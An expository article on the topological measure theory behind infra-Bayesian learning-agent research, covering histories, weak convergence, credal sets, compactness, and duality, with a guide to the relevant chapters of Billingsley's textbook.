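# Which textbooks teach the topological measure theory used in learning-theoretic agent research, and in what order to read them

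## What is topological measure theory, and why do papers on learning agents need it?

Topological measure theory studies measures on topological spaces. A measure assigns sets a size, such as length, mass or probability, so that the size of a countable union of disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes. A topology determines which functions on the space are continuous and which sequences of points converge. On a space with a topology, we can ask when a sequence of measures converges and whether the limits of a family of measures belong to that family. Probabilists developed much of the theory in the mid-twentieth century to prove limit theorems for random processes, where a single outcome is a whole path.

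Research on learning agents adopted the theory for a similar reason. An agent that acts indefinitely produces an endless record of actions and observations, and a hypothesis about its world amounts to a probability distribution over such records. The framework that relies on the theory most heavily is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel set out in a sequence of posts. According to the overview page of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, it grew out of Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda, which uses learning theory to study artificial agents. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said it was meant to deal with non-realizability in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act from rewards or losses. Non-realizability means that the true environment is missing from the agent's list of hypotheses. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents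 Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) regard this as the normal case, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no tractable list can include a full description of it.

An infra-Bayesian agent reasons with a set of probability distributions over infinite histories and judges each plan by the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. Proofs about such sets take limits at nearly every step, and the papers rely on textbooks for the limit theorems.

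### The space of infinite histories

An agent has a finite set A of possible actions and a finite set O of possible observations. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird in front of three levers, each of which either releases seeds or does nothing, so A has three elements, O has two, and each time step yields one of six action–observation pairs. A finite history is a finite sequence of such pairs. An infinite history, also called a destiny in the infra-Bayesian literature, is an infinite sequence of them, and (A×O)^ω denotes the set of all infinite histories.

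Two rules generate a history. The policy π gives the agent's next action after each finite history, or a probability for each action if the agent randomises. The environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each finite history and action. Multiplying along the sequence gives the probability that a history begins with particular pairs:

μ^π(a₀o₀ … a_N o_N) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | earlier pairs) · μ(oₜ | earlier pairs, aₜ), with t running from 0 to N.

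If the bird tosses a fair coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, and lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9, then the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

For histories of a fixed length, this is ordinary finite probability. Infinite histories are harder because there are uncountably many of them if A or O has at least two elements, and each one usually has probability zero. For example, if a lever pays out half the time, any particular record of n results has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The probabilities of individual infinite histories would then all be zero and couldn't describe the distribution, so we have to assign probabilities to sets of histories.

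To say which sets, the papers first put a distance on the space. For two different histories h and h′,

d(h, h′) = γ^t(h,h′),

where t(h,h′) is the first time step at which they differ, counting from 0, and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The distance from a history to itself is 0. With γ = 0.9, histories that differ at once lie at distance 1, histories that first differ at step 10 at distance 0.35, and histories that first differ at step 100 at distance 0.00003. The histories within γⁿ of h are exactly those that share its first n pairs. A set of this kind, all continuations of one finite beginning, is a cylinder set. The bird has six cylinders of depth 1, 36 of depth 2, and countably many in all.

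Open sets are unions of cylinders. The set "seeds appear at least once" is open, because any history in it shows seeds by some finite step, and every continuation from that step is also in the set. Its complement, "seeds never appear", is closed but not open, because seeds can still appear after any finite run of failures. The Borel sets are the smallest family that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. "Seeds appear infinitely often" is a Borel set that is neither open nor closed. A Borel probability measure gives every Borel set a probability, and Δ(X) denotes the set of Borel probability measures on a space X.

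The product formula gives probabilities only for cylinders. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, they extend uniquely to all Borel sets; for details, a footnote in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* cites Theorem 3.1 of Patrick Billingsley's *Probability and Measure* (1995 edition). The theorem requires that whenever a cylinder splits into countably many disjoint cylinders, their probabilities add up to the probability of the whole. This holds here because any cover of a cylinder by open sets has a finite subcover, so a split into disjoint non-empty cylinders has only finitely many parts, and the product formula already adds correctly over finite splits. The result is a measure μ^π on (A×O)^ω, determined by the policy and the environment together.

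### When two distributions count as close

A learning agent improves by approximation, so it matters which distributions count as close to each other. One way to define closeness is by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to the same Borel set. Weak convergence is a weaker condition than convergence in total variation. Measures mₙ converge weakly to m when the integral of f under mₙ converges to the integral of f under m for every bounded continuous function f.

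Point masses show the difference between weak convergence and convergence in total variation. Let m₁, m₂, m₃, … put all their probability on 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … respectively, and let m put all its probability on 1. The integral of a continuous function f under each measure is the value of f at that measure's point, and f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … converge to f(1), so the measures converge weakly to m. But the set {1} has probability 0 under every mₙ and probability 1 under m, so the total variation distance between mₙ and m is 1 for every n, the largest value it can take.

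The same thing happens with histories. Suppose one lever releases seeds at every step, and a faulty copy releases them for the first n steps and then never again. If the bird always presses the lever, each version produces a single history with certainty, and the two histories are γⁿ apart. As n grows, the faulty levers' distributions over histories converge weakly to the working lever's distribution, but each stays at total variation distance 1 from it.

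Which verdict suits the agent depends on what the agent cares about. The usual assumption is that it discounts the future. If ℓₜ is the loss at step t, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history up to that step, the total loss of a history is

L(h) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ ℓₜ,

where the factor 1−γ keeps the total at or below 1. Two histories that agree before step n can differ in total loss by at most (1−γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = γⁿ. That bound is the distance between them. Total loss is therefore a continuous function on the space of histories, and weak convergence of distributions forces expected loss to converge as well. With γ = 0.9 and a lever that fails after 100 steps, the bird loses 0.00003 more than it would with a sound one. It has every reason to treat the two as nearly the same, and during the first 100 steps no experiment could tell them apart anyway.

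The same problem arises without abrupt failures. Suppose one lever pays out with probability 0.9 at each step, independently, and another with probability 0.901. By the strong law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of seeds is 0.9 in almost every history that the first lever generates and in almost none that the second generates, so the total variation distance between the two distributions over infinite histories is again 1. Yet if a step without seeds has a loss of 1, their expected total losses are 0.1 and 0.099. An agent that needed closeness in total variation would not benefit from a better estimate of the payout rate unless the estimate was exact. Under weak convergence, a good estimate gives a good model, which is what a theory of non-realizable learning needs.

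Total variation and weak convergence agree on a finite set, so papers can use total variation for distributions over actions and still need weak convergence for distributions over histories. Weak convergence gives no control over events that depend only on the infinite tail of a history. Each faulty lever above releases seeds only finitely many times, while the sound one releases them forever. For an agent minimising its long-run average loss, every faulty lever would be as bad as possible, so their weak limit, the sound lever, would be misleading. The case for weak convergence rests on discounting, and it weakens as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.999, histories that first differ at step 100 are still 0.90 apart. The same sequences converge for every γ below 1, but results about learning usually let γ tend to 1, and continuity at each fixed γ does not settle what happens in that limit.

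### Credal sets and the worst case

A Bayesian agent that does not know its environment puts one probability distribution over the possible environments and averages over them. Infra-Bayesianism keeps this method for uncertainty that can sensibly be given probabilities. For the rest, called Knightian uncertainty, it uses a credal set, which is a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability measures. Credal sets are older than infra-Bayesianism and are also used outside it. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes closed, convex sets of distributions as a popular way to represent imprecise beliefs in machine learning.

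If the only outcomes are seeds and no seeds, one number p, the probability of seeds, describes a distribution completely. The bird knows that lever 1 has p = 0.4. It knows only that lever 2 has a p from 0.3 to 0.9, so the credal set for lever 2 is that whole interval. Let the loss be 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds, so the expected loss is 1−p. The worst-case expectation of lever 2 is the largest value of 1−p over the interval, which is 0.7, at p = 0.3. Lever 1 has an expected loss of 0.6, so the worst-case agent presses lever 1. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would have an average p of 0.6 for lever 2, expect a loss of 0.4, and press lever 2.

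No single probability measure gives the worst-case expectation of every loss. Suppose a second bird dislikes seeds, so its loss is 1 for seeds and 0 for none. Its worst case for lever 2 is 0.9, at the other end of the interval from the first bird's. The two birds' losses always sum to 1, so their expectations under any single measure would also sum to 1, but their worst cases sum to 1.6. Agents that maximise reward use the smallest expected reward in the set instead. Aryal and colleagues call this value the lower expectation, and their agent chooses the action for which it is highest.

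Making the set convex doesn't change the worst case here, because expected loss is linear in p. No mixture of 0.3 and 0.9 is worse than both, so the two end points give the same worst case as the interval between them. Aryal and colleagues use this in their implementation, which covers problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Their belief sets generalise credal sets, and each element pairs a scaled measure with an extra number. The program stores only the extreme points of these sets and doesn't need topology.

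When histories are infinite, a set of environments can be closed in total variation and still have no worst member. Suppose a lever releases nothing for the first n steps and seeds ever after, and the bird knows nothing about n. If the bird keeps pressing, its total loss is 1−γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.65 for n = 10 and 0.995 for n = 50. The loss approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it, so there is no worst environment. The set of all mixtures of these environments is closed in total variation, but it has no worst member either. Its weak closure also contains the lever that never releases seeds, whose loss is exactly 1. The worst-case value is the same as before, but now a member of the set attains it. For this reason, "closed" in the definition of a credal set over histories has to refer to weak convergence.

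### Why compactness matters

A metric space is compact when every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space, and a continuous function on a non-empty compact space attains its minimum and maximum. Nearly every existence claim in the agent papers depends on this fact, because without compactness a worst environment or a best policy might not exist. The space (A×O)^ω is compact because A and O are finite: in any sequence of histories, infinitely many share the same first pair, infinitely many of those share the same second pair, and so on, which gives a convergent subsequence. By Prokhorov's theorem, the probability measures on a compact metric space also form a compact space under weak convergence. The theorem generally requires a condition called tightness, which compact spaces satisfy automatically. A credal set is a closed subset of this space of measures and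 therefore compact, and expected loss is continuous on it, so a worst distribution exists. Policies also form a compact space, so if the worst-case loss varies continuously with the policy, some policy minimizes it.

Topological measure theory comes up even in the simplest case, where there is a single known environment. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* shows that an optimal policy exists by cutting the loss off at a finite horizon. Only finitely many histories matter up to the horizon, and the product formula makes their probabilities vary continuously with the policy. Discounting makes the loss after the horizon small. The post then argues that the best policy need not randomise, because a randomising policy is a mixture of deterministic ones and cannot beat the best of them. The conclusion is right, but the post writes the mixture as a sum over a countable set.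 With two actions and unlimited time, there can be uncountably many deterministic policies, each with its own distribution over histories, so the sum has to become an integral against a Borel measure on the space of policies.

### The textbooks

Six textbooks together teach the background that the agent papers assume. Patrick Billingsley's *Convergence of Probability Measures* (Wiley, second edition, 1999) is a graduate text on weak convergence in metric spaces, and the publisher's description lists standard measure-theoretic probability and metric-space topology as prerequisites. His *Probability and Measure*, which Wiley reissued in 2012, teaches measure-theoretic probability from the beginning. Cédric Villani's *Optimal Transport: Old and New* (Springer, 2009) is a monograph of nearly a thousand pages on the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution of mass into another, a problem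 that also yields the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between measures. His earlier *Topics in Optimal Transportation* (American Mathematical Society, 2003) is a separate, shorter book.

*Infinite Dimensional Analysis: A Hitchhiker's Guide* by Charalambos Aliprantis and Kim Border (third edition, Springer, 2006) collects the functional analysis that economists use, including the theory of functions whose values are sets. Alexander Kechris's *Classical Descriptive Set Theory* (Springer, 1995) studies Borel sets and related, more complicated sets in Polish spaces, the separable spaces whose topology comes from a complete metric. Vladimir Bogachev's two-volume reference *Measure Theory* (Springer, 2007) starts with the construction of measures and devotes much of its second volume to measures on topological spaces.

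## Which theorems do the agent papers use?

The outside theorems used in a proof about infra-Bayesian agents depend mostly on which outcomes the proof allows. Aryal and colleagues allow finitely many, and their program uses no topology. Proofs about infinite histories use theorems about compactness. The foundational theory that Kosoy and Appel published in 2020 covers every compact metric space. It also uses functional analysis, because it generalises credal sets to infradistributions, whose elements pair a measure with a number. Kosoy and Appel then extended the theory to Polish spaces, such as the whole numbers or the real line, which need not be compact. The proofs for this extension, which begin in *LBIT Proofs 1* ("less basic inframeasure theory"), use the most specialised theorems.

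In the table, C(X) is the space of continuous real-valued functions on X, and "unnamed" marks a theorem that is used in a proof but not named there.

| Proofs | Outcomes | Outside theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Aryal and colleagues | Finite set | None from topology |
| *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* and its proof section | Infinite histories, one known environment | Carathéodory's extension theorem; compactness of the space of policies |
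| Learning proofs for credal sets, 2025 | Infinite histories | Tychonoff; Prokhorov (unnamed); Heine–Cantor; density of Lipschitz functions; KR distance and weak convergence; dominated convergence |
| Foundational theory, 2020 | Any compact metric space | Signed measures as the dual of C(X); Jordan decomposition; convex conjugates; Zorn's lemma |
| *LBIT Proofs 1* | Polish spaces | Hahn–Banach; convex conjugates; Prokhorov (unnamed); Tietze; Michael; Lindelöf |
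| Proofs about pullbacks in the same extension | Polish spaces | Michael; Tietze; measurable selection (unnamed) |

The proofs give few references. The introduction to reinforcement learning cites Billingsley for Carathéodory's theorem. The credal-set proofs cite Theorem 6.9 of Villani's *Optimal Transport: Old and New* and the chapter on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem in N. L. Carothers's *Real Analysis*. *LBIT Proofs 1* refers the reader to Wikipedia for the properties of convex conjugates. The proofs give no reference for Michael's theorem or the Hahn–Banach theorem.

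### Compactness theorems, for any proof about infinite histories

Tychonoff's theorem states that every product of compact spaces is compact. The credal-set proofs use it to show that (A×O)^ω is compact, but a simpler argument is enough. Because (A×O)^ω is a countable product of finite sets, picking subsequences one action-observation pair at a time proves compactness. The same argument works for the space of deterministic policies, which is also a countable product of finite sets because a policy picks one of finitely many actions after each of countably many finite histories.

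Prokhorov's theorem is easy to miss in the credal-set proofs because they treat a credal set as compact from the start. Compactness guarantees that each credal set contains a worst distribution, and that the worst distributions for a sequence of policies have a convergent subsequence.

The KR distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expectations of any function with Lipschitz constant 1, meaning a function whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between those points. The credal-set proofs use one consequence of Villani's theorem, that if distributions converge in KR distance, the expectation of every continuous function converges. For Lipschitz functions, this follows from the definition after rescaling. For other continuous functions, the proofs use approximation by Lipschitz functions, citing Carothers.

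The approximation is elementary on histories. By the Heine–Cantor theorem, a continuous function f on a compact space is uniformly continuous, so for any ε there is an n such that f varies by less than ε among histories with the same first n pairs. Choose one history for each beginning of length n, and let g give every history with that beginning the value of f at the chosen one. Then g is within ε of f everywhere. Two histories with different beginnings are at least γ^(n−1) apart, so if f has values between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant of g is at most γ^−(n−1), which is 2.87 for γ = 0.9 and n = 11. The expectation of g is a finite sum over beginnings, so distributions over histories converge weakly to m exactly when the probability of every finite history converges to its probability under m. A reader who cares only about histories can use this test for most steps that cite Villani.

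Heine–Cantor has a second use in the credal-set proofs, where the loss function may depend on the policy. Uniform continuity then ensures that a small change in policy changes the loss only slightly at all histories at once.

The main learning theorem requires less topology than the lemmas before it. Each hypothesis is a crisp causal law, which maps each policy to a credal set of distributions over histories. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss any policy achieves. A countable class of hypotheses is learnable if one family of policies, indexed by the discount factor γ, has regret that tends to 0 under every hypothesis as γ tends to 1. By the theorem, if the class is learnable and a prior gives every hypothesis positive probability, then policies that are optimal for the prior also learn the class.

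To prove it, take the family that learns the class and average its regret over the prior. Suppose the hypotheses have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Those after the fifth have a total probability of 1/32, and no regret exceeds 1, so they contribute at most 1/32 to the average. For γ close enough to 1, each of the first five regrets is below 0.05, so the average is below 0.1. The same argument works for any positive bound in place of 0.1, so the average tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The optimal policies have an average regret no higher than this. Since regret is never negative, their regret under a hypothesis with prior probability 1/32 is at most 32 times their average regret, so it also tends to 0.

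To reach its last step, the 2025 proof uses the dominated convergence theorem to exchange a limit and an infinite sum. The inequality makes that theorem unnecessary and doesn't require the regret of the optimal policies to have a limit. Topology is used only in the earlier lemmas, which guarantee that a best policy exists.

### Duality theorems, for infradistributions

A credal set is not enough for an agent that has to update on what it sees while keeping to its original plans. Suppose the bird gets a reward of 1 in dry weather, and in wet weather it can press a lever for a possible reward of 1. Its credal set contains two distributions and their mixtures. The first gives wet weather probability 0.5 and the lever a success rate of 0.6. The second gives wet weather probability 0.2 and the lever a success rate of 0.1.

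Before the weather is known, pressing the lever in the wet has a total expected reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 under the first distribution and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 under the second, so the first is the worst case. If the bird sees rain and simply conditions each distribution, the second becomes the worst case, with an expected reward of 0.1. The bird may then reject a plan that it rightly preferred earlier.

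Infradistributions avoid the reversal by recording how much the weather that did not occur contributes to the expected reward under each distribution. Each element is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure on the remaining outcomes and b is the recorded contribution. Here one pair has a measure of total mass 0.5 and b = 0.5, and the other has a measure of total mass 0.2 and b = 0.8. The value of a reward function f is the smallest m(f) + b over the set, where m(f) is the integral of f under m. A final rescaling gives the constant rewards 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1. Here that means subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5. The lever's value after rain is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, and the first distribution remains the worst case.

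Let h(f) be the value that an infradistribution H gives to f. The function h is concave because it is a minimum of affine functions. It is also continuous, it never decreases when f increases, and it satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The central theorem of the foundational theory includes the converse, that every h with suitable versions of these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. We can therefore define an operation either on infradistributions directly or on their functions h, whichever is easier. For instance, the function h of a mixture of infradistributions is an ordinary weighted average of their functions h.

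The translation back starts from the fact that each pair in H gives a function m(f) + b that is never below h(f). The theorem recovers H as the set of all such pairs:

H = {(m, b) : b ≥ supremum over f of h(f) − m(f)}.

The right-hand side of the inequality is a convex conjugate, a standard construction in convex analysis. Recovering h from H requires two outside theorems. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives, for each f, a linear function plus a constant that touches h at f and is never below h. The Riesz representation theorem then identifies the continuous linear functions on C(X) with integrals against finite signed measures, which can assign negative values to some sets. In the lever example, where the success probability is between 0.3 and 0.9, let x be the reward for seeds and y the reward for none. Then h is the smaller of 0.3x + 0.7y and 0.9x + 0.1y. These two expressions are the touching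 functions, and their coefficients are the two extreme distributions.

Duality also shows when a set of pairs reduces to a credal set. Call a pair minimal if no other pair in the set has the same measure and a smaller b. *LBIT Proofs 1* shows that every minimal pair has b = 0 exactly when h(af) = a·h(f) for every a ≥ 0, and that every minimal measure has total mass 1 exactly when h(c + f) = c + h(f) for every constant c. If both conditions hold, the minimal pairs are the measures in a credal set, each paired with b = 0. The credal-set proofs of 2025 start from this special case, so they don't need Hahn–Banach or conjugates.

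The 2020 version on compact spaces is more complicated because it allows signed measures in the pairs. The Jordan decomposition splits a signed measure into a positive and a negative part. A pair (m, b) is admissible if b is at least the total size of the negative part, or equivalently, if m(f) + b is non-negative for every f with values between 0 and 1. Adding an admissible pair to an element of H never lowers its value, so all of them can be added, which gives one standard set for each h. The theory then needs a proof that every element of this set is the sum of a minimal element and an admissible pair, where "minimal" now means that no non-zero admissible pair can be subtracted without leaving the set.

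The 2020 proof uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, for this step, but a reader can follow the foundations without it, because simple minimisation also works. Let Φ(m, b) = b + m(X)/2, the value that a pair gives to the constant reward 1/2. For an admissible pair, Φ is at least half the total size of m and at least half of b, so it is positive unless the pair is zero. For any element M of the set, Φ bounds the size of the elements that differ from M by an admissible pair. These elements therefore form a compact set by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, and Φ has a minimum there. An element where Φ is smallest must be minimal, because subtracting any non-zero admissible pair would lower Φ further.

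### Theorems for spaces that are not compact

On a Polish space, mass can escape to infinity, so the extension adds a condition to prevent it. Let h now be a function on C_b(X), the bounded continuous functions on X. A set C is an ε-almost-support for h if any two functions f and f′ that agree on C satisfy |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε·d(f, f′), where d(f, f′) is the largest difference between them. The condition is that h has a compact ε-almost-support for every ε > 0. For an ordinary probability measure, this means that for every ε > 0, some compact set carries all but at most ε of the probability.

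Without the condition, the set H that should correspond to h can be empty. Suppose the outcome is a whole number N, and let h(f) be the lower limit of f(N) as N grows, so the agent knows only that N is enormous. This h is concave and monotone, satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and never changes by more than f does. But H is empty because no pair (m, b) satisfies m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. Changing f at one number, by any amount in either direction, leaves h(f) the same, so m must give that number mass 0. Hence m is zero everywhere, and the inequality fails for the constant reward f = b + 1, where the left side is b and the right side is b + 1.

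The example shows a gap in *LBIT Proofs 1*. Its proof that the two forms of an infradistribution match treats the finite signed measures as the full dual of C_b(X), and it remarks that this part needs only the continuity and concavity of h. The identification is correct on a compact space but fails on the whole numbers, where some continuous linear functions on C_b(X) are not integrals against any measure. The theorem is still true because its conditions include compact almost-supports, and the argument that closes the gap appears later in the same proof. That argument shows that if a linear function plus a constant is nowhere below h, its linear part is at most ε on any function between 0 and 1 that vanishes on C. This bound and Dini's theorem on C imply that the linear part tends to 0 along every sequence of functions that decreases to 0 at each point. The Daniell–Stone theorem then represents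 the linear part as a measure. A reader should work through the later argument before the claim that the two forms match.

For a set of pairs, the corresponding condition is that the measures in it lie in a compact set. *LBIT Proofs 1* passes between the two versions using the full form of Prokhorov's theorem, without naming it: a family of measures on a Polish space has compact closure if and only if it is tight and its total masses are bounded. Tightness was automatic on infinite histories, but here the proof has to establish it.

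The lower limit over the whole numbers causes trouble for supports as well. A closed set is a support of h if h gives the same value to any two functions that agree on it. For the lower limit, the numbers above any given n form a support, but the intersection of all these sets is empty. If an infradistribution has compact almost-supports, the intersection of all its supports is again a support, so we can speak of *the* support. The proof starts with finite intersections, using Tietze's theorem to extend a continuous function from a closed set to the whole space. For countably many supports, it restricts to compact sets that shrink towards their intersection in Hausdorff distance. It then uses the Lindelöf property to reduce any larger family to a countable one. This last step lists the supports by infinite ordinal numbers, but it needs only a countable base of open sets.

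Michael's selection theorem is the most advanced tool in the extension. A correspondence assigns a set of values to each point, and the theorem gives conditions under which there is a continuous function whose value at each point lies in that point's set. *LBIT Proofs 1* uses it in its first lemma. Given functions f and f′ that differ by at most δ on a compact set C, the lemma gives a continuous f″ that equals f′ on C, stays within δ of f everywhere, and is no further from f′ than f is.

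A formula does the same job:

f″(x) = max(f(x) − δ, min(f(x) + δ, f′(x))).

It defines f″ by limiting f′ to values within δ of f. For example, if f is 0 everywhere, f′(x) is the smaller of |x| and 5, and C is the interval from −1 to 1, then δ = 1 and f″(x) is the smaller of |x| and 1. The pointwise maximum and minimum of two continuous functions are continuous, so this construction doesn't need a selection theorem.

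When C is an ε-almost-support and h has Lipschitz constant λ, the second lemma uses f″ to bound the difference between h(f) and h(f′) by λδ + ε·d(f, f′). The printed statement puts δ and ε in the wrong terms, but the later application has them right.

Michael's theorem is more relevant to a proof about pullbacks. Suppose a continuous map g sends detailed states to coarse ones, and an agent has an infradistribution over the coarse states. The pullback of that infradistribution is the least informative infradistribution over detailed states that agrees with it. To show that the pullback has compact almost-supports, the proof needs a continuous function on the coarse states whose value at each y is at most the minimum of a function f′ over the detailed states that g sends to y.

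That minimum can be discontinuous. For example, let the detailed states be the interval from 0 to 1 and the separate point 2. Let g leave the interval fixed and send 2 to 1/2, and let f′ be 1 on the interval and 0 at 2. The minimum is then 1 at every coarse state except 1/2, where it is 0. Clipping against such a bound may not give a continuous function. Michael's theorem still applies, because the minimum can only jump downwards at a point. This gives the condition the theorem needs, which the proof verifies.

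The same proof relies on another selection theorem without naming it. The proof turns each measure on the coarse states into one on the detailed states by choosing, for every coarse state y, a distribution on the detailed states that g sends to y. The choice must depend measurably on y for the resulting integral to be defined. A measurable selection theorem guarantees that such a choice exists.

Updating on an uncertain observation also leads out of compact spaces. Let L(x) be the probability that outcome x produces the observation. After the update, only outcomes with L(x) > 0 remain, and they form an open set, which may lack some of its limit points. *LBIT Proofs 1* repairs this with a new distance,

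d(x, y)·min(1/L(x), 1/L(y)) + |1/L(x) − 1/L(y)|,

for an original distance d that never exceeds 1. If X is the interval from 0 to 1 and L(x) = x, the points 0.1 and 0.01 were 0.09 apart and are now 90.9 apart. Points near the excluded 0 move infinitely far away, so no sequence that converges in the new sense ends there. The post checks every property of the new distance by hand, although a general theorem already states that an open subset of a Polish space is Polish.

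### Do the newer papers need less topology?

The later papers seem to need less topology, but they also treat narrower problems. The 2020 theory uses duality, and its extension to Polish spaces also uses selection theorems. The 2025 credal-set proofs need only compactness, but they assume that every hypothesis is a map to credal sets, which excludes the pairs that updating creates. Aryal and colleagues, in 2026, need no topology in their program. They keep the pairs but allow only finitely many outcomes, so a measure is a list of numbers and duality reduces to finite-dimensional convex geometry.

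The result that the worst-case loss varies continuously with the policy appears in both the 2020 sequence, for infradistributions, and the 2025 proofs, for credal sets, so it allows the fairest comparison. The later proof spells out more steps but follows the same plan and uses compactness in the same way. This suggests that the subject got simpler but the topology needed for a given result did not change.

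Six sets of proofs are far too few to show a trend, especially since five belong to one line of work that began with Kosoy and Appel, and the sixth implements it. They do support the narrower claim that you can predict which theorems a proof will use from its space of outcomes and whether it uses credal sets or infradistributions, and that its date adds little. If someone extended the program of Aryal and colleagues to infinite histories and kept its update rule, the proofs would need the duality theorems again.

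## What does Billingsley teach, and how much of it is needed?

Chapter 1 of Billingsley's *Convergence of Probability Measures* covers Prokhorov's theorem (spelled "Prohorov" in the book), which the credal-set proofs and *LBIT Proofs 1* both depend on. The chapter runs from page 7 to page 79 of the second edition, and the agent papers require about 27 of those pages.

| Section | Pages | Contents | Use for agent proofs |
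|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–14 | Borel probability measures on a metric space; tightness of a single measure | Read |
| 2 | 14–24 | Portmanteau theorem; tests for weak convergence | Read |
| 3 | 24–38 | The same theory in terms of random variables | Pages 30–32, for unbounded quantities |
| 4 | 38–57 | Cycles of random permutations; prime divisors | Skip |
| 5 | 57–65 | Prokhorov's theorem | Read |
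| 6 | 65–79 | Non-separable spaces; Prokhorov metric | Skip at first |

Billingsley stars Sections 4 and 6 as optional on a first reading. He assumes no functional analysis and refers readers to the third edition of his *Probability and Measure* for standard facts of measure theory. He proves what he needs about metric spaces in an appendix, including the compactness of countable products of compact spaces. Sections 1, 2 and 5 have 40 problems between them, and the notes at the back give help with six of them.

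### The portmanteau theorem

The portmanteau theorem (Theorem 2.1) gives several ways to check weak convergence. Let m₁, m₂, … and m be Borel probability measures on a metric space. The following conditions are equivalent:

- mₙ converges weakly to m.
- The integral of f under mₙ converges to the integral of f under m for every bounded, uniformly continuous f.
- lim sup mₙ(F) ≤ m(F) for every closed set F.
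- lim inf mₙ(G) ≥ m(G) for every open set G.
- mₙ(B) converges to m(B) for every Borel set B whose boundary has probability 0 under m.

The boundary of B is the set of points that are limits both of points in B and of points outside it. The inequalities allow for mass that reaches a closed set only in the limit, as with the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … and the set {1}.

Billingsley gets from functions to closed sets by using f(x) = max(0, 1 − d(x, F)/ε), which is 1 on F and 0 at points further than ε from F. Then mₙ(F) is at most the integral of f under mₙ, which converges to the integral of f under m, and that is at most the probability under m of the points within ε of F. As ε shrinks, this probability falls to m(F). Taking complements gives the condition for open sets. A set B lies between its interior and its closure, which have the same probability under m if the boundary of B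 has probability 0, so mₙ(B) converges to m(B).

The argument returns to functions by writing the expectation of a function f with values between 0 and 1 as the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that f > t. If f is continuous, the boundary of the set where f > t lies inside the set where f = t, which has positive probability for at most countably many t. The probabilities therefore converge for all other t, and so do the expectations.

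Applied to histories, the theorem gives a second proof that weak convergence means convergence of the probability of every finite history. A cylinder is open, and it is also closed because its complement is the union of the other cylinders of the same depth. Its boundary is therefore empty, so the cylinder's probability converges under weak convergence.

Conversely, suppose the probability of every finite history under mₙ converges to its probability under m, and let G be an open set. Each history in G has a shortest beginning whose continuations all lie in G. These beginnings define countably many disjoint cylinders with union G. For any ε > 0, finitely many of these cylinders have total probability at least m(G) − ε under m. Their total probability under mₙ converges to their total under m, so lim inf mₙ(G) ≥ m(G) − ε. Since this holds for every ε > 0, the condition for open sets follows.

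If a lever releases seeds with probability 0.4 at each step and the bird keeps pressing it, the event "seeds appear at least once" splits into the cylinders "seeds", "none, seeds", "none, none, seeds" and so on. The first five have total probability 0.92.

The earlier proof by approximating continuous functions used the compactness of the space. This one uses only that there are countably many cylinders, so it also works when O is infinite, provided that the limiting probabilities belong to a probability measure m. Billingsley proves the corresponding result for sequences of real numbers in Example 2.4. He has to check boundaries there because some sets that restrict finitely many coordinates are not both open and closed.

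The inequalities are also useful for losses that aren't continuous. Suppose the bird's loss is 1 if seeds never appear and 0 otherwise. The event that seeds never appear is closed, so the expected loss of a weak limit is at least the lim sup of the expected losses. A compact credal set therefore has a worst distribution, which is the limit of a convergent subsequence of distributions whose expected losses approach the supremum. Billingsley's Problem 2.6 extends the inequality to every bounded upper semicontinuous function, meaning one that can jump up but not down at a limit.

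A bird that dislikes seeds has no such guarantee. Let its loss be 1 if seeds ever appear and 0 otherwise. Lever n does nothing for n steps, then releases seeds once with probability 1 − 1/n. Otherwise it never releases them. The expected loss of lever n is therefore 1 − 1/n, but the levers converge weakly to one that never releases seeds, which has loss 0. The smallest credal set containing all these levers has expected losses arbitrarily close to 1, but none equal to 1. Discounted loss avoids this problem because it is continuous.

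### Tightness and Prokhorov's theorem

A family of probability measures is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set has probability above 1 − ε under every measure in the family. The family is relatively compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges weakly to some probability measure, which need not belong to the family.

Billingsley proves that every tight family on a metric space is relatively compact (Theorem 5.1) and that the converse holds if the space is separable and complete (Theorem 5.2). The credal-set proofs need only Theorem 5.1, while *LBIT Proofs 1* needs both.

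The proof of Theorem 5.1 builds the limit measure from its values on countably many compact sets:

1. Choose compact sets K₁ ⊂ K₂ ⊂ … such that mₙ(K_u) > 1 − 1/u for every n. Cut them into small compact pieces using a countable family of open sets, and let 𝓗 be the countable collection of all finite unions of pieces.
2. Choose a subsequence along which the probability of the first set in 𝓗 converges, then a subsequence of that one for the second set, and so on. Taking the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on gives a single subsequence that works for every H in 𝓗. Let α(H) be the limit.
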